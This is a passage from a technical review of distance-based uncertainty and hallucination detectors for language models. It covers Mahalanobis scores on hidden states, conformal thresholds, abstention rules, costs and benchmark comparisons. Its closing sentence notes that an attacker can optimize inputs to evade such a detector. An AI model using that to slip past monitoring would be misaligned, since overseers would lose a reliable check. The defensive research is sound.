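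On the short-answer datasets, the combined score gave Llama a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on a range of other datasets, better than either of its parts. It scored exactly 0.57 under each of the three larger shifts, which suggests that almost every answer had passed the halfway point. For Gemma, it beat probability on familiar data (0.67 against 0.64) but did slightly worse in the mildest transfer test. It cannot help with long outputs, where sequence probability is no better than chance.

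Two details could affect these results. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of the rule, and SciQ is also one of the three test sets. And if the ranking uses the same examples as the Gaussian fit, new answers from a familiar dataset will look too distant. Vazhentsev's group divided their data for the same reason, and ranking against held-out examples would avoid the problem here.

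### Later methods for tokens and layers

Several later papers keep the correct-answer reference but change what they compare with it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) fits one Gaussian to features of tokens from correct predictions and another to those from incorrect ones. It then gives the distances from both Gaussians and the model's confidence to a trained calibrator. The second Gaussian can help when a token is unusual even for correct answers. For example, if a feature has a mean of 0 in correct answers and 3 in incorrect ones, with a variance of 1 in both, a token at −3 has a squared distance of 9 from the correct answers, so it looks suspicious under a single Gaussian. But its squared distance from the incorrect answers is 36, so it is much more likely to come from a correct one.

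Using fewer features makes it possible to fit a separate Gaussian for each item in the vocabulary. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026), which concerns training models that reason about images, does this with two features per token, a visual score and an entropy, using correct solutions only. Each Gaussian needs five numbers, compared with more than eight million for a full Gaussian on 4,096 features. The method treats a token as unreliable when its squared distance exceeds 9.21, which happens for 1% of samples from a two-feature Gaussian. Even a correct solution of 200 tokens should therefore contain about two such tokens.

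Other methods avoid averaging over tokens. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, measured how much a token's vector varies from layer to layer. One of their measures scales the vectors from all layers to length 1, averages them, and subtracts the length of the average from 1. The result is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 0.29 for two vectors at right angles. They combined this with a measure of overall spread and the entropy of the next-token probabilities, then trained a small transformer on the whole sequence of tokens. In one of their examples, a model wrongly places the city of Praia in Portugal, and the spread jumps at the word "Portugal", though an average over the sentence would hide much of that jump.

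On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the method from Srey and colleagues had an average AUROC of 80.9%, compared with 76.7% for SAPLMA, 75.8% for TAD, 74.6% for SATMD with probability and 65.8% for perplexity. SATMD with probability was the best method on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, with 90.8%. On MMLU it scored 47.9%, although in the original tests it had a PRR of 0.836 there with a similar model. Nearly every method was close to chance on this version of MMLU, so the difference probably comes from how Srey and colleagues set up the task.

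Other methods compare whole sets of token vectors without fitting a Gaussian. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how far the token vectors of one answer would have to move to match those of another. This requires no reference set, but sampling several answers takes more computation. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) needs only one answer and uses maximum mean discrepancy, another distance between distributions. With Mistral 7B, its AUROC on BBC summaries was 0.93, compared with 0.70 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. On CoQA, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

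Averaged vectors are still used when the reference set is narrow. *LPDS* (2026) studies variations of a single problem that keep its logic but change its difficulty. It measures how far a response's average hidden state is from the average hidden states of responses to variations the model answered correctly. The reference responses all follow the same reasoning, so differences in topic and format should affect the distance much less than in a mixed reference set, where they dominate it.

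## From score to decision: thresholds, costs and rival scores

A distance only ranks inputs or answers, so a system needs a threshold to act on it. Above that threshold, the system can withhold the answer, send the answer to a person to check, or pass the request to another model. A good threshold depends on how far familiar inputs usually lie from the mean, how rare unfamiliar inputs are, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

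### Why the chi-square cutoff misleads

If we know the true mean and covariance of 1,024 Gaussian features, the chi-square distribution implies that 95% of familiar inputs score below about 1,100. A threshold at that value should then flag only 5% of them. But with an estimated covariance, the inflation described earlier pushes many more over the threshold:

| Effective sample size | Average distance of new familiar inputs | Share flagged at 1,100 |
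|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 1,280 | 99.8% |
| 10,240 | 1,138 | 76% |
| 102,400 | 1,034 | 8% |
| True covariance known | 1,024 | 5% |

Even with ten examples per feature, the textbook threshold rejects three quarters of familiar inputs. Heavy tails and clusters in real features also change this share, in ways the formula does not capture.

It is safer to set the threshold from measured distances, using familiar examples that played no part in fitting the Gaussian or choosing the layer. With 999 such examples, a threshold at the 950th smallest distance flags 5% of new familiar inputs on average.

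The held-out examples have to resemble the familiar inputs the system will receive, including in length if the score averages token vectors. A threshold set on long texts will flag many ordinary short ones. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths avoids this, but each threshold needs its own held-out examples.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a number between 0 and 1. For n held-out calibration examples, it is

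p = (1 + number of calibration distances at or above the new one) / (n + 1)

If 19 of 999 calibration distances are at or above the new input's distance, its p-value is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 is the same as flagging every input whose distance exceeds the 950th smallest calibration distance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses scores that are low for outliers, so the inequality in its formula points the other way.

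For a familiar input, the probability of getting a p-value of t or less is at most t. If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 calibration examples, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 2% chance of being among the 20 largest. This holds even if the features aren't Gaussian or the score isn't useful. A badly fitted Gaussian will miss more unfamiliar inputs, but it won't raise the false alarm rate.

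The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but each user has only one. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the actual false-alarm rate will lie between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. With only 99 examples, about one calibration set in ten would give a rate above 8%. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but tests using them detect fewer outliers.

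The guarantee no longer holds if the familiar inputs change. If a hospital calibrates a detector on one scanner and then buys another, ordinary scans from the new machine may all get small p-values. The guarantee also fails if the calibration examples were also used to fit the covariance, because this makes their distances too small.

Unfamiliar examples hidden in the calibration set cause a different problem. Suppose 69 of the 999 calibration examples lie further out than the new input, but only 19 of them are familiar. The 50 unfamiliar ones raise the p-value from 0.02 to 0.07, so the input passes a 5% test it should have failed. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually makes the test too lenient. But if the hidden outliers score lower than familiar inputs, the test can raise too many false alarms. That could happen with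 the filtered brain recordings, which had smaller distances than the originals.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The probability that an input is familiar depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, as well as on the p-value. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the input has a 2% chance of being familiar.

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them unfamiliar. Its detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar requests and 5% of the familiar ones, rates that would normally correspond to an AUROC above 0.9. It flags 90 unfamiliar requests and 495 familiar ones, so only 15% of the flagged requests are unfamiliar.

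A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more. Suppose it catches 60% of the unfamiliar requests and flags 0.5% of the familiar ones, which gives 60 true alarms and about 50 false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the costs. If reviewing an alarm costs $1 and always fixes the problem, the totals are:

| Policy | Total if each miss costs $20 | Total if each miss costs $5 |
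|---|---|---|
| No detector | $2,000 | $500 |
| Looser threshold (90% caught, 5% false alarms) | $785 | $635 |
| Stricter threshold (60% caught, 0.5% false alarms) | $910 | $310 |

When a miss costs $5, the looser threshold is worse than having no detector at all.

In these figures, every unfamiliar request counts as a problem, but the model may answer many of them correctly and make most of its mistakes on familiar ones. With the error rates used earlier for classifiers (50% on unfamiliar inputs and 5% on familiar ones), the looser threshold would flag only about 13% of all mistakes. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers is therefore better off using graded answers to choose the threshold, comparing error rates above and below each candidate value.

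One can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of fixing the share of familiar inputs flagged. Given p-values for m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the highest rate we accept. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets.

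The procedure may need a large calibration set, though, because the smallest possible p-value with n calibration examples is 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 requests, a q of 10% and 999 calibration examples, no p-value is below 0.001, and kq/m only reaches 0.001 when k is 100. The procedure therefore flags either no requests or at least 100. With 9,999 calibration examples, it can flag as few as ten.

### Alarms over many tokens

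False alarms accumulate quickly when a system tests every generated token. If each token in a good answer independently has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, 99.4% of good 100-token answers would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

Keeping false alarms to 5% of answers would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per token. A conformal p-value can only get that small with at least about 2,000 calibration tokens. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so their false alarms tend to cluster, and fewer answers would be affected than if tokens were independent.

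Calibrating on whole answers removes the need to model this dependence. We record the largest token distance in each held-out answer and compare the new answer's largest distance with these values. The resulting p-value is valid however the tokens within an answer are related, provided that the answers are independent. Long answers have more chances to contain an extreme token, so without a correction for length, most false alarms will be long answers.

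Combining the p-values of many tokens or requests into one test is riskier. Fisher's method, a standard way to do this, adds up their logarithms and assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values are not independent, because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many test points as calibration examples, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of about 20.5%.

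### Choosing when a model should abstain

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* uses a threshold to decide when a model should say "I don't know". The threshold comes from the uncertainty scores of n calibration questions:

1. Choose the share of questions to answer, 1 − α.
2. Set the threshold τ at the calibration score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), counting from the smallest and rounding up.
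3. Answer a new question only if its score is at most τ.

With 999 calibration questions and a target share of 70%, τ is the 700th smallest score, and the model answers 70% of new questions on average. That guarantee concerns only how often the model answers. Bayes' rule gives the accuracy of the answers:

P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) × P(correct) / P(answered)

Suppose the model gets 599 of the 999 calibration questions right, and 540 of those have scores of at most τ. By the ranking argument, a new question that the model gets right has at least a 540/600, or 90%, chance of passing the threshold. The probability of answering is at most 70.1%, and the model's accuracy is 599/999, or about 60%. The formula then gives an accuracy of at least 77% on the questions it answers.

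This guarantee is only approximate, although the paper presents it as holding for any sample size. The formula requires the model's true accuracy, but the method uses the accuracy measured on the calibration set. In the example, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which becomes about 2 points in the final figure.

This procedure works with any uncertainty score. The paper's score applies the Mahalanobis distance to features that describe how each token's vector changes between layers. These features measure how much each feed-forward block contributes, how far the vector turns, and how closely it aligns with the average directions for right and wrong answers. A trained calibrator combines the model's confidence with the distances to two Gaussians.

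The paper tests the score on six datasets of factual questions, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. For each dataset, half of the data go to the Gaussians, 30% to the calibrator, 10% to the threshold and 10% to the test. Averaging the reported AUROCs over the six datasets gives, in percent:

| Score | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 65.5 | 72.0 | 66.3 |
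| Semantic entropy | 63.2 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| Token-level relative distance, without regression | 51.5 | 53.5 | 61.3 |
| Geometric features with calibrator | 79.2 | 80.0 | 76.5 |

With the new score, the models were right on an average of 75.0% of the questions they answered. The score's advantage over other scores shrinks as the models answer a larger share of questions, because they reject fewer.

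A distance can evidently contribute to a good predictor when its features are chosen for the purpose and a calibrator is trained on graded answers. But the comparison does not show that the new score beats the best earlier method based on token distances, which also uses a regression over layers and the sequence probability. The calibrator seldom helped the seven rival scores the paper tried it on, which did not include token distance.

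### Storage and computation

A covariance matrix for 4,096 features takes 67 MB in single precision (4 bytes per entry). Storing one for each of 32 layers takes 2.1 GB, and the background Gaussians for the relative distance take another 2.1 GB. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take about 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

Computing the plain distance for one token takes about 16.8 million multiplications per layer, or 537 million for all 32 layers. The model itself uses roughly one multiplication per parameter to process a token, or about 8 billion. The plain distance adds about 7% to the arithmetic, and the relative distance adds about 13%. In measurements, the relative distance added only 5.3% to 7.6% to the running time, perhaps because a processor can score all the tokens of a finished answer together.

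One way to reduce storage and arithmetic is to write the inverse covariance as WᵀW, where W is triangular, and compute the distance as the squared length of W(z − μ). Half of W is zero, so this halves both without changing the score. Keeping only the 256 directions of highest variance reduces both by a factor of 16, but it discards the low-variance directions. Using a single layer instead of 32 saves the most.

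The memory each matrix needs grows with the square of the number of features. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers of 8,192 features, so each matrix would take 268 MB and the full set about 21 GB. A model with 32 layers has only 252 geometric features per token, so their covariance matrix takes just 0.25 MB. But computing these features takes extra work, and the memory required grows with the square of the text's length.

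### Distance as a hallucination detector

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* provides the broadest recent comparison. It tests 46 uncertainty scores on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. A hallucination here is a statement that the evidence available to the model does not support, even if the statement is true.

The study uses four tasks. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked passages that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions, and LongWiki asks for long answers whose claims a second model checks against Wikipedia. NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things, and the model makes an error if it plays along. The distances use token vectors averaged over each answer, with a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 examples from the same task. The AUROCs for detecting errors,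 averaged over the three models, were:

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| LongWiki | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Each of the two distances was among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. On three tasks they were well below chance, so hallucinated answers tended to look more typical than sound ones. The study suggests that hallucinations need not look unusual, because the model generates them in the same way as its other answers. That would explain an AUROC near chance (0.5), but not one as low as 0.27.

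Length may explain part of the gap. Longer RAGTruth answers contain hallucinations more often. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contain them, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The averaged vector of a long text also tends to lie closer to the mean, so hallucinated answers would get smaller distances. But length cannot explain the whole gap, because on LongWiki, over 99% of Llama 2 13B's answers reached the 256-token limit and the distance still had an AUROC of only 0.35.

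Reversing the score would raise its AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.73, higher than the average of any other score there, but it is hard to know when to reverse it. On NonExistentRefusal, the distance had an AUROC of 0.18 with Llama 2 7B and 0.60 with Llama 2 13B, so reversing it would raise the AUROC for the 7B model and lower it for the 13B model.

The fit was also poor, because a thousand examples cannot determine a covariance matrix for 4,096 or more features. The study's relative distance is the difference between the square roots of the two distances, so it no longer corresponds to a ratio of densities. These results count against the distance as standard software computes it on averaged vectors, but they do not test the token-level version.

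No score was reliable in every setting. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether likely alternative words would change the meaning, came closest, with average AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73. When the study kept the model fixed and changed the task, the rankings of the scores were barely correlated (Kendall's τ of 0.09 to 0.13), so a score that works on one task needs to be retested on each new one.

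### Rival scores compared

A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from a new vector to its closest reference vectors, or to the k-th closest. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so it can handle several clusters where a single Gaussian would count the gap between them as in-distribution. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it did about as well as the relative Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD images.

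The computation and memory it needs grow with the number of stored vectors. Searching 100,000 vectors of 4,096 features takes about 410 million multiplications and 1.6 GB for one layer, about 24 times as much of each as the Mahalanobis distance. With fewer than 4,096 stored vectors, it needs less of both than the Mahalanobis distance, and a full covariance matrix estimated from so few vectors has no inverse. It is therefore an obvious alternative for small reference sets, but neither the hallucination study nor Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on language models.

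Other rival scores have different requirements. Sequence probability needs only the probabilities of the generated tokens. Semantic entropy needs several sampled answers and a second model to group them by meaning. A trained probe such as SAPLMA needs activations and graded answers, as does token-level Mahalanobis distance combined with a regression.

The table below compares them using Vazhentsev and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B. The PRRs are averages over five datasets: SamSum, MedQUAD, TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU. "Other data" means the training examples came from the other datasets in their collection.

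| Score | Access needed | Graded answers | Added running time | PRR, own data | PRR, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | No | Almost none | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers and their probabilities | No | Several hundred percent | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | Yes | 0.04% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Token distances with sequence probability | Activations and token probabilities | Yes | 7.6% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
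| HUQ with token distances | Activations and token probabilities | Yes | 5.3% | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Semantic entropy was the slowest of these scores and did worse than sequence probability on all five datasets. It does better on some other datasets, and it nearly matched sequence probability on PreciseWikiQA.

HUQ's lead on other data is largely due to MMLU. Without MMLU, its average there is 0.38, compared with 0.36 for sequence probability. SAPLMA's drop to 0.04 may not be typical either, because it held up much better when Stacey and colleagues retested it.

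No one can compute any of the distances from a model's text and token probabilities alone, so only the company that runs a closed model can use them. The tests in these three papers cover models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, all with openly available weights. Vazhentsev and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models as large as Llama 3 70B, so it remains unknown how well the distance works at that size or beyond. An attacker can optimize an input to get a small distance, and a threshold calibrated on ordinary inputs offers no guarantee against that.
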